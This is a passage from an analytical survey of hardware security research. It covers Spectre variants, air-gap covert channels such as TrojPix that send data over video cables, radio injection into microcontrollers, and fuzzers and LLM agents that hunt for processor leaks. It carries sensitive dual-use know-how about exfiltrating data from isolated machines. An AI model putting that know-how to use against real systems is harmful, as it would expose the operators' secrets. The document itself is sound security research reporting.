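Among the recent attacks, Branch Privilege Injection has the best claim to a new mechanism, because it depends on the order of events inside the predictor, which nobody outside Intel had described. The discovery behind Inception, that non-branch instructions can trigger predictions, also counts as a new mechanism. VMScape and both Cloudflare attacks fit categories that Canella and colleagues had already defined. Interrupt Injection combines Inception with a new way to get past a fix, so whether it is new depends on whether one counts underlying causes or ways to attack.

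Manufacturers publish little about their predictors, which makes it harder for outsiders to find new mechanisms. *Exploiting Inaccurate Branch History in Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) derives new attacks from two features that it calls "widely implemented but underdocumented". The leaks were unforeseen uses to the designers, who knew how the features worked, but closer to unforeseen effects to a researcher who had to discover the features by experiment.

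A few people account for many of the finds. Kaveh Razavi's group at ETH Zurich produced Retbleed, Inception, Branch Privilege Injection and VMScape, and worked on the Phoenix attack on DDR5 memory. Trujillo helped develop Inception there before he moved to MIT. If success depended only on the number of attempts, the finds would probably be spread more widely, so skill seems to matter. But that skill is largely accumulated knowledge of particular processors, together with the equipment and software to probe them. The concentration may also be because few other groups were looking.

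### Evidence of real use

Nobody has publicly documented criminals or a government stealing data with Spectre, but working exploits exist outside universities. In 2021 a researcher found some on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning. They appeared to come from a commercial kit for testing companies' security, and there was no evidence that anyone had used them against a victim.

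This is partly because the attacks are awkward to use. Canella and colleagues counted only five academic papers that had exploited leaky code in real software, and they found that the more dangerous patterns were uncommon in the Linux kernel. Kaspersky notes that earlier Spectre research did not usually work through a realistic scenario, and considers the threat much greater for cloud customers, who are also most at risk from Rowhammer.

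A Spectre attack changes no files and leaves no entry in a normal log, so the absence of known cases is weaker evidence that none have happened than it would be for ordinary break-ins. Intel said in August 2026 that it had not observed "a real-world end-to-end attack" on its processors, but it was commenting on Interrupt Injection and has an interest in the answer. Schwarzl and Pedersen report no signs of active exploitation on Cloudflare's system over the previous three years. Cloudflare watches for these attacks more closely than most companies do, but for part of that time its detector would have missed an attack like theirs.

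## Signals to and from computers cut off from networks

Malicious software normally sends stolen data out over a network. Operators of military networks, some industrial control systems and some cryptocurrency wallets block this route with an air gap, which means they keep the machines physically separate from every outside network. But an isolated computer still consumes power and gives off heat, radio waves, sound, light and magnetic fields. Malicious software can vary these emissions on purpose and use them as a covert channel. Since 1998 researchers have published dozens of ways to do this. In 2025 a German group showed that radio signals can also travel the other way, into devices that have no radio.

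### How software changes what a computer emits

Each time a logic gate charges and discharges, the energy it took from the supply leaves as heat and a little radio. A processor does this with a vast number of gates, billions of times a second. Guri (2015), in *BitWhisper*, gives the usual approximation for the total power:

$$P \approx \alpha C f V^2.$$

Here $C$ is the capacitance of the whole processor, $f$ its clock frequency, $V$ its supply voltage, and $\alpha$ the fraction of the capacitance that is active. The running program determines $\alpha$, and modern processors also raise $f$ and $V$ when they have more work to do. A program without special privileges can therefore vary the power in any pattern its author wants by alternating between heavy calculation and idling.

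Nearly all of this power ends up as heat, which warms the case and the air around it. The current that feeds the processor also creates a magnetic field that grows and shrinks with the workload. *ODINI* (2018) describes how to use this field to get data out of a computer inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves but has little effect on slowly changing magnetic fields. But the field fades quickly with distance, so magnetic channels reach about a metre at best.

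Currents that change rapidly also radiate radio waves, and a conductor radiates better when its length is closer to the wavelength. A one-millimetre track on a chip is a very poor aerial, but the wires between a processor and its memory are much longer. *GSMem* (Guri, Kachlon and colleagues, 2015) describes software that made these wires transmit at mobile-phone frequencies by issuing memory instructions in a pattern. Using several memory channels at once strengthened the signal. Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel, who developed many of these attacks, later used memory again in RAMBO. Another of his attacks, COVID-bit, controls low-frequency radiation from the computer's power supply by changing the processor's workload.

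Fans and disks make sound, and so do coils and capacitors, which flex slightly as the current through them changes. *PIXHELL Attack* (2024) describes malware that makes a screen's components emit sound by displaying particular patterns of pixels, so the attack works on a computer without loudspeakers. Light is the easiest emission to control, because a program can often switch a keyboard's indicator lights on and off directly.

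A program can also signal through an attached device. In *SPECTER*, Choi, Jung and Yoon (2026) used administrator rights to switch USB devices between active and inactive states. This made a phone plugged into the computer start and stop charging, and an app on the phone, or a person watching the charging symbol, could read one bit every four or five seconds. The light on a USB mouse carried one bit per second. These channels are slow, but the data never passes through the USB data wires that security software usually monitors.

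### A video cable as a transmitter

*TrojPix* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the fastest of the recent channels, which uses the cable between a computer and its monitor. To send a picture over a digital video cable such as HDMI, the computer converts each pixel's eight-bit red, green and blue values into ten-bit patterns and sends the three patterns along three pairs of wires. The wires in a pair carry opposite signals, so most of their radiation cancels, but some escapes. Different colours produce different bit patterns, which radiate slightly differently.

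The team first changed only the lowest bit of the blue value in one region of the screen. The eye can barely detect this, but a magnetic probe near the cable picked up the change. For a 1920 × 1080 picture refreshed 60 times a second, the strongest emissions were at 148.5 MHz (the rate at which the cable sends pixels) and at twice that frequency.

A practical receiver is too slow to follow individual bits in the cable, but it can measure the average emission over a run of neighbouring pixels. The malware slightly alters every pixel in the run to send a 1 and leaves them unchanged to send a 0. For longer distances, it brightens one row and darkens the next by the same amount. The eye averages the two rows, but their radio signals add together. None of 50 volunteers noticed any change. The malware can also display a black screen, so the monitor looks off while the cable transmits.

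The peak rate and the maximum distance come from different tests. The team measured the peak rate of 8.1 million bits per second at 20 metres, with a receiver that took 20 million samples a second. It reached the maximum distance of 208 metres outdoors, where it recovered one complete packet and reported no rate. A more realistic test sent a 10-megabyte file over 10 metres in 41.6 seconds, or about 2 million bits per second. At 120 metres, 9 per cent of the bits were wrong before error correction. A 30-centimetre concrete wall made little difference at 10 metres.

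### How much a channel can carry

Claude Shannon's theory of communication, published in 1948, gives the maximum rate of a noisy channel:

$$C = B \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right).$$

In this formula, $C$ is the capacity in bits per second, $B$ is the bandwidth (the width of the frequency range the channel carries) in hertz, $S$ is the power of the received signal and $N$ is the power of the noise. At any rate below $C$, a good enough code can make errors as rare as the sender likes, but no code can do this at rates above $C$. Doubling the bandwidth doubles the capacity if the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. Doubling the power of a signal already much stronger than the noise adds only about one bit per second for each hertz of bandwidth.

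Heat carries data slowly, mainly because a computer case takes minutes to warm up and cool down. Guri's BitWhisper sends data between two desktop computers standing up to 40 centimetres apart. One runs a heavy workload to heat its neighbour, which detects the change with its own temperature sensors. The receiving software read the sensors every two seconds, but the channel carried at most eight bits an hour. The sensors also report temperature only to the nearest degree, so the sender has to cause a fairly large change.

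TrojPix has far more bandwidth. With a typical cable and monitor at 20 metres, Zhang and colleagues measured a signal about 36 times as strong as the noise. A receiver taking 10 million samples a second can capture a band of about 10 MHz. If the same ratio held across that whole band, the limit would be

$$10^7 \times \log_2(1+36) \approx 52 \text{ million bits per second}.$$

The team achieved 3.8 million at that sampling rate, about 7 per cent of the limit. Better coding could close some of the gap, and a better receiver also helps. Doubling the sampling rate to 20 million a second raised the measured rate to 8.1 million. In open space the received power falls with the square of the distance, so a receiver at 208 metres gets roughly a hundredth of the power it would get at 20 metres.

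The rate decides what a channel is useful for. A 4,096-bit cryptographic key takes

$$\frac{4{,}096}{1{,}000} \approx 4 \text{ seconds at 1,000 bits per second}, \qquad \frac{4{,}096}{8} = 512 \text{ hours} \approx 21 \text{ days at 8 bits per hour}.$$

*BeatCoin* (2018), a study of how malware could steal the private keys of isolated cryptocurrency wallets, treats BitWhisper as less relevant because it is so slow. The keys are only 256 bits long, but sending one at eight bits an hour would take 32 hours.

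The table lists the best reported rate and distance for eight channels. The figures for ODINI, AirHopper, GSMem and TEMPEST-LoRa come from a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, and the others come from the papers on each attack. AirHopper (2014) sends FM radio signals from a video cable to a phone. *TEMPEST-LoRa* (2025) also uses the video cable, but produces a signal that works with LoRa, a low-power radio system common in sensors and meters. Earlier radio channels usually needed a highly specialised receiver near the target.

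| Channel | Medium | Best rate | Greatest distance | Receiver | Time for a 4,096-bit key at best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitWhisper, 2015 | Heat | 8 bits/hour | 0.4 m | Sensors in a neighbouring computer | 21 days |
| SPECTER, 2026 | USB device state | 1 bit/s | Within sight of the device | Phone, or a person or camera | 68 minutes |
| ODINI, 2018 | Magnetic field | 40 bits/s | 1 m | Magnetic sensor | 102 seconds |
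| SmartAttack, 2025 | Ultrasound | 50 bits/s | More than 6 m | Smartwatch | 82 seconds |
| AirHopper, 2014 | Radio from video cable | 480 bits/s | 7 m | Mobile phone | 9 seconds |
| GSMem, 2015 | Radio from memory wires | 1,000 bits/s | 1.5 m | Mobile phone or software radio | 4 seconds |
| TEMPEST-LoRa, 2025 | Radio from video cable | 21,600 bits/s | 87.5 m | LoRa receiver | 0.2 seconds |
| TrojPix, 2026 | Radio from video cable | 8.1 million bits/s | 208 m | Software radio with directional aerial | 0.5 milliseconds |

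Zhang and colleagues' comparison lists TrojPix's best rate and greatest distance together, although they come from separate tests, and it may do the same for the other attacks. A channel may therefore not reach its best rate at its greatest distance.

The figures in *SmartAttack* (Guri 2025) also rest on little data. A computer sent data to a watch on the user's wrist, using a tone of 18.5 kHz for a 0 and 19.5 kHz for a 1, both too high for most adults to hear. At 50 bits per second from a laptop's speakers, the reported error rate was 12.5 per cent at six metres, zero at seven, 100 per cent at eight and zero again at nine. Apart from the total failures, the error rates in the paper are all close to multiples of one in 24. Each one therefore probably comes from a single 24-bit message, which is too short to give a reliable rate. At five bits per second, the laptop's reported error rate was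 zero out to nine metres.

### What engineers already knew

Security services knew about these emissions long before anyone published a covert channel. According to an internal history that the US National Security Agency declassified in 2007, an engineer at Bell Telephone's laboratories noticed during the Second World War that an oscilloscope elsewhere in the room showed a spike whenever a cipher machine advanced by a step. He found that he could read the secret message from the spikes. To convince the army, Bell's engineers recorded the signals from a building across the street and recovered about three quarters of the text.

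The US government later gave its work on the problem the code name TEMPEST, which now also refers to the standards that limit emissions from equipment handling secrets. The public learned more in 1985, when the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed that somebody outside a building could use a television set and some inexpensive additions to reconstruct the picture on a computer screen inside.

Van Eck's method was a side channel, because the screen leaked its contents without help from software. In 1998 Markus Kuhn and Ross Anderson turned it into a covert channel, which they called Soft Tempest. Their software displayed fine patterns of dots that made the screen radiate an AM radio signal carrying data the attacker chose. TrojPix uses the same idea with a digital cable, subtler changes to the picture and a much better receiver.

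By the time most of the channels in the table appeared, specialists already knew that computers leak signals and that software could control the leak. They had even named some of the channels that remained to be tried. Guri acknowledges in the BitWhisper paper that Steven Murdoch had earlier suggested heat as a covert channel for future work. *ODINI* sorts air-gap channels into electromagnetic, magnetic, acoustic, thermal and optical ones, and *PIXHELL Attack* adds electrical ones. A physicist could have written much the same list in 1998 by asking what forms of energy a computer gives off. The later work established which components emit strongly enough and how fast each channel runs. These uses were unforeseen only in a weak sense, because researchers expected most of them to work before trying them.

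### Radio reception by devices without a radio

Getting data into an isolated device is harder, because something in the device has to respond to the signal. Earlier methods relied on a component that already sensed the outside world. Researchers sent ultrasound to microphones, infrared light to security cameras and laser light to indicator LEDs, which produce a small current when light falls on them. *Oops! Had the silly thing in reverse* (2019) examines attacks through status LEDs. In 2016 a French group sent a computer 2.5 bits per second by disturbing its temperature sensor with kilowatts of radio power.

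Staat, Davidovich and Paar (2025), in *Talking to the Airgap*, did without any sensor. They used microcontrollers, small computers on a single chip that run wallets, drones and household equipment, and relied on three ordinary features of the hardware:

1. **The copper tracks on the circuit board act as aerials.** The team's main test used a frequency of 868 MHz, at which a quarter of a wavelength is about nine centimetres, not far from the size of a small circuit board.
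2. **The chip's input circuits convert the signal to a lower frequency.** They respond slightly differently to the positive and negative halves of a fast oscillation, so the oscillation leaves behind a small, steady change in voltage. A crystal radio works in the same way.
3. **An analogue-to-digital converter measures the change.** Most microcontrollers have one, to turn a voltage from a battery or sensor into a number. It is far too slow to follow the radio wave itself, but it can register the shift.

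Software then averages the readings. The attacker switches the transmitter on for a 1 and off for a 0.

The team searched for the parts of a board that would respond instead of trying to calculate them. On two devices they connected the converter to every available input in turn, tried 64 settings of the chip's pins and stepped the transmitter through 81 frequencies between 200 and 1,000 MHz. For each combination they compared 32 readings with the transmitter on and 32 with it off. Their main test board has 87 possible inputs, which makes more than 450,000 combinations, nearly twice as many tests as Thompson's genetic algorithm ran. Many of the pin settings behaved alike, so the team needed only eight for the other devices.

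All 14 devices tested responded to radio signals. They included eight cryptocurrency wallets, some of them advertised as air-gapped, a hobby drone, several development boards and two boards that the team designed. On the main test board 53 of the 87 inputs responded, but on one wallet only two of 44 did. On another wallet the most sensitive input was a converter channel that the chip's maker lists as reserved, with no documented use. These tests used bare circuit boards one metre from an aerial that could transmit 20 watts, and some device cases weakened the effect.

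To test communication, the researchers sent about 12,000 random bits to the main board at 1,000 bits per second. At three metres every bit arrived correctly. At 20 metres 781 of 12,565 bits (6.2 per cent) were wrong, which standard error correction could repair by lowering the data rate. A test through a concrete wall at five metres gave similar signals. The paper's higher figure of 100,000 bits per second comes from a different experiment, in which the researchers could still make out a pattern of alternating ones and zeros. That experiment does not show that a message would arrive intact at that speed.

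Twenty watts is a lot for a concealed transmitter. With a low-power transmitter of about 0.05 watts, the range fell to one metre and the error rate was 7.9 per cent. The receiving pin cannot do its normal job while it is receiving. In the experiments an ordinary computer decoded the recorded readings, so an attacker would still have to build the decoder into the device's software. The researchers think this would take moderate effort.

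Layzell's evolved radio also used circuit-board tracks as an unplanned aerial, but it could not decode a message, and his search found it by accident. Staat and colleagues expected to find reception, because engineers have studied radio interference in electronics for decades and regulators require manufacturers to test for it. They used a search to find where on each board reception was strongest.

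The reception was therefore an unforeseen use of a well-known effect. It is surprising mainly because designers had treated interference as a fault to suppress and assumed that a device without a radio could not receive messages. Tests under the TEMPEST standards measure only what a device emits, although metal shielding would block signals in both directions.

Staat and colleagues' results also carry over between devices better than Thompson's tone discriminator did. They tested six boards of the same model, and 55 combinations of input and setting produced a response on all six. An attacker could therefore buy one copy of the target device, search it and use the results on another. If the target had a custom board, the attacker would have to guess which combinations work.

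### Malware has to get in first

All the covert channels in the table, and the radio reception method, require the attacker's code to be running already on the isolated device, whereas a side channel such as van Eck's does not. TrojPix needs only the rights of an ordinary program, but SPECTER needs an administrator's. BitWhisper also needs malware on the neighbouring computer, and SmartAttack needs it on the watch. Staat and colleagues ran their own code on the wallets by unsoldering the original chips and fitting blank ones of the same type. They argue that real attackers could get in by tampering with the supply chain or breaking the wallet's software protection, but these are separate attacks with their own difficulties.

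Attackers have got malware onto isolated networks before, usually on a USB drive that somebody plugged in, and they could use the same drive to carry data out. Yisroel Mirsky, who co-wrote the BitWhisper paper, defended the heat channel to Scientific American by saying that a simple command, such as one to destroy data, needs only about five bits. At eight bits per hour, five bits take less than 40 minutes. Staat and colleagues make a similar case for radio. Attackers often want to change their instructions after the malware is in place, and they may be unable to arrange a second USB drive or tampered delivery.

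In 2021 the Slovak security company ESET counted at least 17 malware frameworks that attackers had built over the previous 15 years to reach isolated networks, all of which used USB drives to cross the gap. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) repeats much of the list, including Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and Agent.btz, which infected a classified US military network. It also describes USBCulprit, discovered in 2020, which searches a computer for documents and hides encrypted copies on any USB drive it finds. The copies leave the building when somebody carries the drive to another machine.

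ESET reported in 2014 that the espionage group Pawn Storm, also known as APT28, was using USB drives to steal data from isolated computers, according to SecurityWeek. In October 2024 ESET described another group, GoldenJackal, which had also used USB drives to reach isolated machines, at a South Asian embassy in Belarus and at a government organisation in a European Union country.

The choice makes sense on capacity alone. Somebody who carries a full 64-gigabyte drive out of a building once a day moves an average of

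$$\frac{64\times10^{9}\times 8 \text{ bits}}{86{,}400 \text{ s}} \approx 5.9 \text{ million bits per second},$$

which is close to TrojPix's peak and three times what it managed in its file test. The drive also needs no aerial nearby, and the person who carries it need not know that it holds anything. Emission channels offer more to an attacker where an organisation has banned USB drives, as SecurityWeek says many have, though a ban also makes it harder to get the malware in.

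ESET can only describe malware that somebody found, and a radio or heat signal leaves no record once it stops. But the program that produced the signal would still be on the infected machine, and analysts who examined it would probably notice code that varied the workload or the screen in a regular pattern. The known frameworks contain no such code, which suggests that well-funded espionage groups have rarely needed these channels, though a group that nobody has caught could have used them.

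## Automated search for hardware flaws, and what each further discovery costs

Staat and colleagues tried more than 450,000 combinations of settings on a circuit board, and they knew what signal to look for because they had switched on the transmitter themselves. Researchers looking for a leak that nobody has described have no such signal to check for, so they fuzz processors and memory chips, feeding them large numbers of generated inputs and watching for behaviour that breaks a specification.

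The hard part of automating the search for hardware flaws is deciding what counts as a flaw. A fuzzer for ordinary software can often wait for the program to crash, but a processor that leaks secrets still gives the right answers. Where a manufacturer has written a rule down, a tool can compare the chip with the rule, or with other chips meant to follow it. RISCVuzz, listed in *SoK*, a survey of hardware fuzzers (Murali, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026), runs the same instructions on several processors and looks for disagreements. It exposed GhostWrite, a fault in one Chinese-designed processor that lets an ordinary program write anywhere in the computer's memory. Leaks of the Spectre kind break no written rule. One method for finding them is to compare two runs on the same processor that differ only in a secret, since the runs should look identical to anyone who is not entitled to know it.

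### Two runs that should look the same

Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025), in *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, used this idea to test the barriers between virtual machines, between programs, and between programs and the operating system. Their method, model-based relational testing, repeats five steps:

1. Generate a program. A person first writes a template that fixes the order of events, for example "the victim's virtual machine runs, then the attacker's". The tool fills the gaps in the template with random instructions.
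2. Generate data. The tool fills the memory and registers of both parties with random values, 50 different sets for each program.
3. Run the program on the real processor with each set, and record which cache lines the attacker could tell had been in use.
4. Run the program on a model, a software emulator that records only what specialists already accept as leaking. In these tests that meant the addresses the victim read and wrote and the branches it took.
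5. Look for two sets of data that give the attacker the same starting values and produce the same record in the model. If the real measurements differ, something about the victim's data has escaped by a route that the model does not contain.

Write $\sigma^V$ for the victim's data, $\sigma^A$ for the attacker's, $p$ for the program and $\mu$ for the state of the processor at the start. The processor passes if, for every pair of data sets 1 and 2,

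$$\sigma_1^A=\sigma_2^A \;\text{ and }\; \text{Contract}(p,\sigma_1^V)=\text{Contract}(p,\sigma_2^V)\;\Rightarrow\;\text{Measure}(p,\sigma_1,\mu)=\text{Measure}(p,\sigma_2,\mu).$$

"Contract" is the model's record and "Measure" is what the attacker sees. Suppose the victim stores 5 at some address in one run and 9 at the same address in the other. The model's record is the same for both runs because it includes the address but not the number. If the attacker's measurement changes with the number, the tool reports it, which requires no theory of how the number leaked.

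Real measurements also vary by chance, so the tool takes 15 measurements for each set of data and compares the two collections using Pearson's chi-squared test. When it finds a difference, it repeats the comparison with 40, 160 and finally 320 measurements, and reports only differences that persist. This method found known leaks about ten times faster than taking 320 measurements every time.

The team ran 304 campaigns of up to 100,000 programs each on six Intel and AMD processors, taking 88 machine-days and more than 20 billion measurements. The tool detected all six known kinds of leak that the set-up could have revealed, reproduced six known flaws in patches, and found four new leaks. The most serious, CVE-2024-36357, affects AMD's Zen 4 design. If the attacker's virtual machine reads from an address the victim's machine has also used, the victim's cached value changes how long the attacker's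 next operations take. An attacker can use this to read another customer's recently used memory one bit at a time. The second leak exposed roughly the last 32 values the operating system had stored. The other two revealed only minor configuration data, which AMD decided not to protect, but they contradicted its claim that its processors were immune to leaks of that type.

When the paper appeared, AMD had issued fixes for the Zen 4 leak, but the researchers still did not know its cause. They thought the instructions they had found might be only one of many ways to trigger it. The leak resembles Thompson's tone discriminator, which also worked before anyone could explain it.

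But the search relied on much more human knowledge than Thompson's did. The researchers wrote the templates, the model of accepted leaks and more than 3,500 lines of code to control the processor. They built every configuration, including those that revealed the four new leaks, around conditions that had produced at least one leak before, such as page-table errors. They also inspected every report by hand and discarded two as noise. The tests did not cover attacks that train another program's branch predictor, so they could not have found most of the recent variants of Spectre v2.

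### Hammering patterns and timing channels

Memory is easier to fuzz, because a flipped bit is obvious. The program writes known data, hammers some rows and checks whether the neighbouring data has changed. The difficulty is the number of possible patterns. Patrick Jattke and colleagues, mostly at ETH Zurich, observed that every published Rowhammer pattern hammered its rows evenly, which made the hammering easy for the Target Row Refresh defence in DDR4 memory to detect. Their experiments suggested that order, regularity and intensity mattered, so their fuzzer, Blacksmith, randomises how often each group of rows appears in the pattern (its frequency), when it first appears (its phase) and how many times in succession the program hammers it (its amplitude).

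In 2021 researchers ran Blacksmith for 12 hours on each of 40 DDR4 modules, or 20 machine-days in total, and flipped bits on all 40, 2.6 times as many modules as the best earlier method. Rowhammer and gaps in the chips' defences were already known. The new result was that a modest search was enough to defeat every module tested. The researchers' main contribution was describing memory access patterns by a few quantities that affected the defence, since a random list of row numbers would almost never have produced a useful pattern.

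Osiris, published in the same year by Daniel Weber and colleagues at CISPA, a German research centre, searches for timing channels in processors. According to *μRL* (Tol, Derya and Sunar, 2025), each test has three parts: the first puts a component of the processor into a known state, the second may disturb that state, and the tool times the third. If the timing depends on whether the second part ran, the three parts form a channel, whichever component is responsible.

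The space grows quickly even with one instruction in each place. Tol and colleagues count 12,598 usable instructions on one Intel processor, which gives

$$12{,}598^3 \approx 2\times10^{12}$$

triples. At 4,500 measurements a second, the fastest rate that Oleksenko and colleagues achieved, trying each triple once would take 14 years. Designers of such tools therefore have to cut the list down before they start. Osiris found four new timing channels on Intel and AMD processors. *BETA* (2024) describes a later tool that ran for more than 100 hours on four processors and found 20 channels. Eight were new, and the other 12 included four that Osiris had reported. A timing channel on its own only gives an attacker a way of observing something. Stealing data also requires a victim whose secret affects the timing.

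### Looking inside the processor, or doing without a model

Software fuzzers track which parts of a program each test input reaches, and keep the inputs that reach somewhere new to build further tests. Commercial processors expose little of this information. Lenzen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Fuzzilicon*, obtained it for one cheap Intel chip, the Celeron N3350, through a debugging mode that Intel reserves for its own engineers. This mode let them alter the chip's microcode, the small built-in programs that carry out complicated instructions, to record which parts of it had run. They could monitor 32 of about 32,000 microcode addresses at a time, so covering them all would take about 1,000 rounds. Better scheduling reduced the overhead by a factor of up to 31.

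Fuzzilicon's detector, like relational testing, compares two runs that should agree, but it needs no model. For each program, the tool generates a second version with extra instructions that force the processor to finish each step before starting the next. If the two versions end with different register values, this suggests that speculation or reordering has gone wrong. Lenzen and colleagues took the idea from the discovery of Zenbleed, an AMD flaw made public in 2023.

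They report five significant findings, including two previously unknown vulnerabilities in which the microcode itself speculates. The tool also rediscovered the µSpectre class without help. *Analyzing and Exploiting Branch Mispredictions in Microcode* (2025) had described that class on the same family of processors after manual research. The rediscovery is a useful check because the flaw was known to exist, though the tool's designers knew about it too. The tests reached 16.27 per cent of the microcode locations that the tool could monitor, so most of the microcode remains unexplored even on this chip. The method also depends on people first working out how to unlock the debugging mode and rewrite the microcode, neither of which Intel documents.

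The CISPA group built its next tool, *TREVEX* (2026), to address the limits of existing automated methods. According to the paper, those methods either look for variants of known attacks or need something that outsiders seldom have, such as the chip's design files, an emulator or a list of permitted leaks. TREVEX needs none of these and looks for any unexpected movement of data between two contexts, such as two programs, during transient execution.

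The team ran it on 20 processor designs from Intel, AMD and the Chinese manufacturer Zhaoxin. It detected the known vulnerabilities on affected machines and found a new one on AMD processors, Floating Point Divider State Sampling. Even a malicious website could use this flaw to read data belonging to the operating system. The team also found a new variant of a floating-point attack from 2021 and showed that Zhaoxin's processors were vulnerable to that attack. SecWest's *TREVEX and VVI* (2026) reports that AMD treated the variant as covered by its existing advisory.

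The new AMD leak closely resembles an older one. Divider state sampling, in which a failed integer division exposes an earlier result, was among the known leaks that Oleksenko and colleagues' tool detected in 2025. TREVEX found a counterpart in the floating-point divider. TREVEX needed no template of the attack, but its designers drew on earlier transient-execution attacks when they built its detector. In *Phantom Trails*, de Faveri Tron, Isemann and colleagues warn that fuzzers built on templates of known vulnerabilities risk overfitting to them. If most newly found flaws resemble old ones, this may be because flaws cluster or because researchers have mostly searched in the same places.

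### An agent that learns which instructions to try

Tol and colleagues' own tool uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its choices according to a reward. The program, or agent, builds a sequence of up to ten instructions. At each step it picks a family of instructions, then one member of the family, then the data it works on. If every position could hold any of the 12,598 instructions, there would be about $10^{41}$ sequences. The reward is

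$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{discarded speculative work} + \text{bytes leaked}}{\text{number of instructions}},$$

with a cap that is five times higher when bytes have leaked, and a penalty of −10 for a sequence that causes an error. To count leaked bytes, the environment checks whether instructions that should not have run left a known pattern in the cache. It then adds a barrier against speculation and checks that the pattern disappears.

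The team collected 27 days of data on an Intel Skylake-X processor and 20 days on a Raptor Lake, and spent $2.46 on a language model that turned the instruction sequences into numbers for the agent. After analysing the best sequences by hand, the researchers identified eight ways of starting transient execution that they believe nobody had documented. Two worked on both processors, one only on Skylake-X and five only on Raptor Lake. The agent also rediscovered known mechanisms.

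One of the eight involves two old groups of arithmetic instructions, MMX and x87, which share registers. Intel's manual tells programmers to run a clean-up instruction when they finish using MMX, to avoid "undefined behavior". The agent omitted it, and the processor lost track of an arithmetic error while continuing to execute instructions that it later discarded. Programmers agree to avoid undefined behaviour, as they do Agarwal's forbidden region between 0 and 1, but a search that scores only results is not bound by that agreement.

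These discoveries are triggers, which do not cross a security boundary by themselves. To read the operating system's memory, Tol and colleagues repeated the Meltdown attack with a new trigger and switched off the Linux defence against Meltdown. The paper also does not establish how much the learning contributed. The average reward rose over a ten-day run, which suggests that the agent improved, but the researchers did not compare it with a random generator given the same detector and machine time. They also supplied the detector, the reward and the choice of hardware counters for the agent to watch, all based on earlier attacks.

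### Language models that read the documentation

Two systems from 2026 use large language models to decide what to test. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SCAgent, which looks for ways one iPhone app can work out what the user is doing in another. One part reads Apple's documentation and proposes a measurement that might reveal the activity, such as a statistic on memory or network use. Another part checks whether the measurement exists, whether an app without special permissions can make it, and whether it distinguishes activities. It sends rejected proposals back to the first part with the reasons.

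The system found 39 measurements that nobody had reported, spread over 24 system interfaces. The designers had given it the channels from earlier iPhone studies as a starting point, so they tested how much the new ones were worth alone:

| Task | All channels | Without channels known from earlier studies |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 100 apps is open | 98.1% correct | 95.0% correct |
| Which of 100 websites the user is visiting | 96.7% correct | 90.1% correct |

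Blocking every channel in the earlier literature would therefore have done little to protect users. These leaks come through the operating system's interfaces, though hardware may influence the readings. The type of leak was familiar, since researchers had already shown that such statistics could reveal a user's activities, and Apple had made some of them less precise in response. The individual statistics were also documented. SCAgent found unforeseen uses, in the sense defined earlier, by reasoning from published facts and testing the result, whereas μRL and the fuzzers mostly run tests and keep what they find.

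*ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has a more limited aim, which is to find out how a processor with a secret design behaves, for example how many return addresses it can store. Attackers and defenders both need to know this before they can start. Five copies of a language model share the work of designing an experiment, reviewing it, writing the test program, diagnosing failures and drawing the conclusion. The researchers supplied 26 questions, drawn from the conditions that known Spectre attacks need.

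On a processor whose design is public, the system attempted each of 16 questions with known answers five times. It was right in 65 of the 80 attempts, or 81.3 per cent, and answered all but one question correctly at least once. The question it never got right asked how long transient execution lasts. On the SiFive P550, a commercial processor with an undisclosed design, it reached conclusions on 23 of the 26 questions. Lyu and colleagues do not claim any new vulnerability.

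Their comparisons show how much accuracy depends on checking the evidence. A single copy of the same model, without the final evidence check, was right in 17.5 per cent of attempts. The full system used nearly 13 million tokens (the units of text that language models process) per attempt, about four times as many as the single copy. In one test without the check, the agents found that a simulated processor read memory faster in order than in shuffled order, and concluded that it was fetching data ahead of need. They were wrong, because that feature was switched off. With the check, the system identified the missing measurement that would distinguish this explanation from the alternative, made it, and got the answer right.

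### Why known bugs get cheaper and new ones do not

Most of these searches could run on more machines, but the number needed depends on whether the searcher wants to find the same flaws sooner or more flaws in the same time. Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk studied this for ordinary software in 2020, using more than four years of processor time and almost 300 open-source programs. With twice the machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. But finding a fixed number of additional bugs in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines by a fixed factor. In their illustration, each additional bug found within 24 hours might require doubling the number of machines.

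The reason is that some bugs are much rarer than others. Suppose a program has a series of bug classes. One random test in 1,000 triggers the first class, one in 10,000 the second, one in 100,000 the third, and so on, each ten times rarer than the last. If class $i$ has probability $p_i$ per test, the number of classes that a fuzzer can expect to have found after $n$ tests is

$$S(n)=\sum_i\left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right].$$

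Each term is the chance that at least one of the $n$ tests triggered that class. The results below assume that one machine runs 100,000 tests a day.

| Machines | Average time to find the one-in-100,000 class | Classes expected within a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 day | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2.4 hours | 3.7 |
| 100 | 14 minutes | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 minutes | 5.7 |

A thousand machines find the third class of bug a thousand times faster than one machine does, but in a day they find only three more classes than it does. Most of their tests trigger bugs the fuzzer has already found.

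This depends on how much the classes differ in rarity. If the program instead had 50 classes, each turning up in one test in ten million, one machine would find on average 0.5 of them in a day, ten machines 4.8, and a hundred machines 32. The yield would grow almost in proportion to the number of machines until the classes began to run out.

Oleksenko and colleagues' timings suggest that processor leaks vary in rarity too. They repeated each successful search ten times with different random programs. The tool detected 85 per cent of the leaks within 20,000 programs and 93 per cent within 40,000, and it missed 4 per cent altogether. If all the leaks had been equally hard to trigger, the tool would have caught 85 per cent of the remainder in the second 20,000 programs, reaching about 98 per cent, and would have missed almost none by the end, so some leaks were evidently much rarer than others.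 The repeated searches also covered only leaks that the first search had found, so the sample probably leaves out the rarest.

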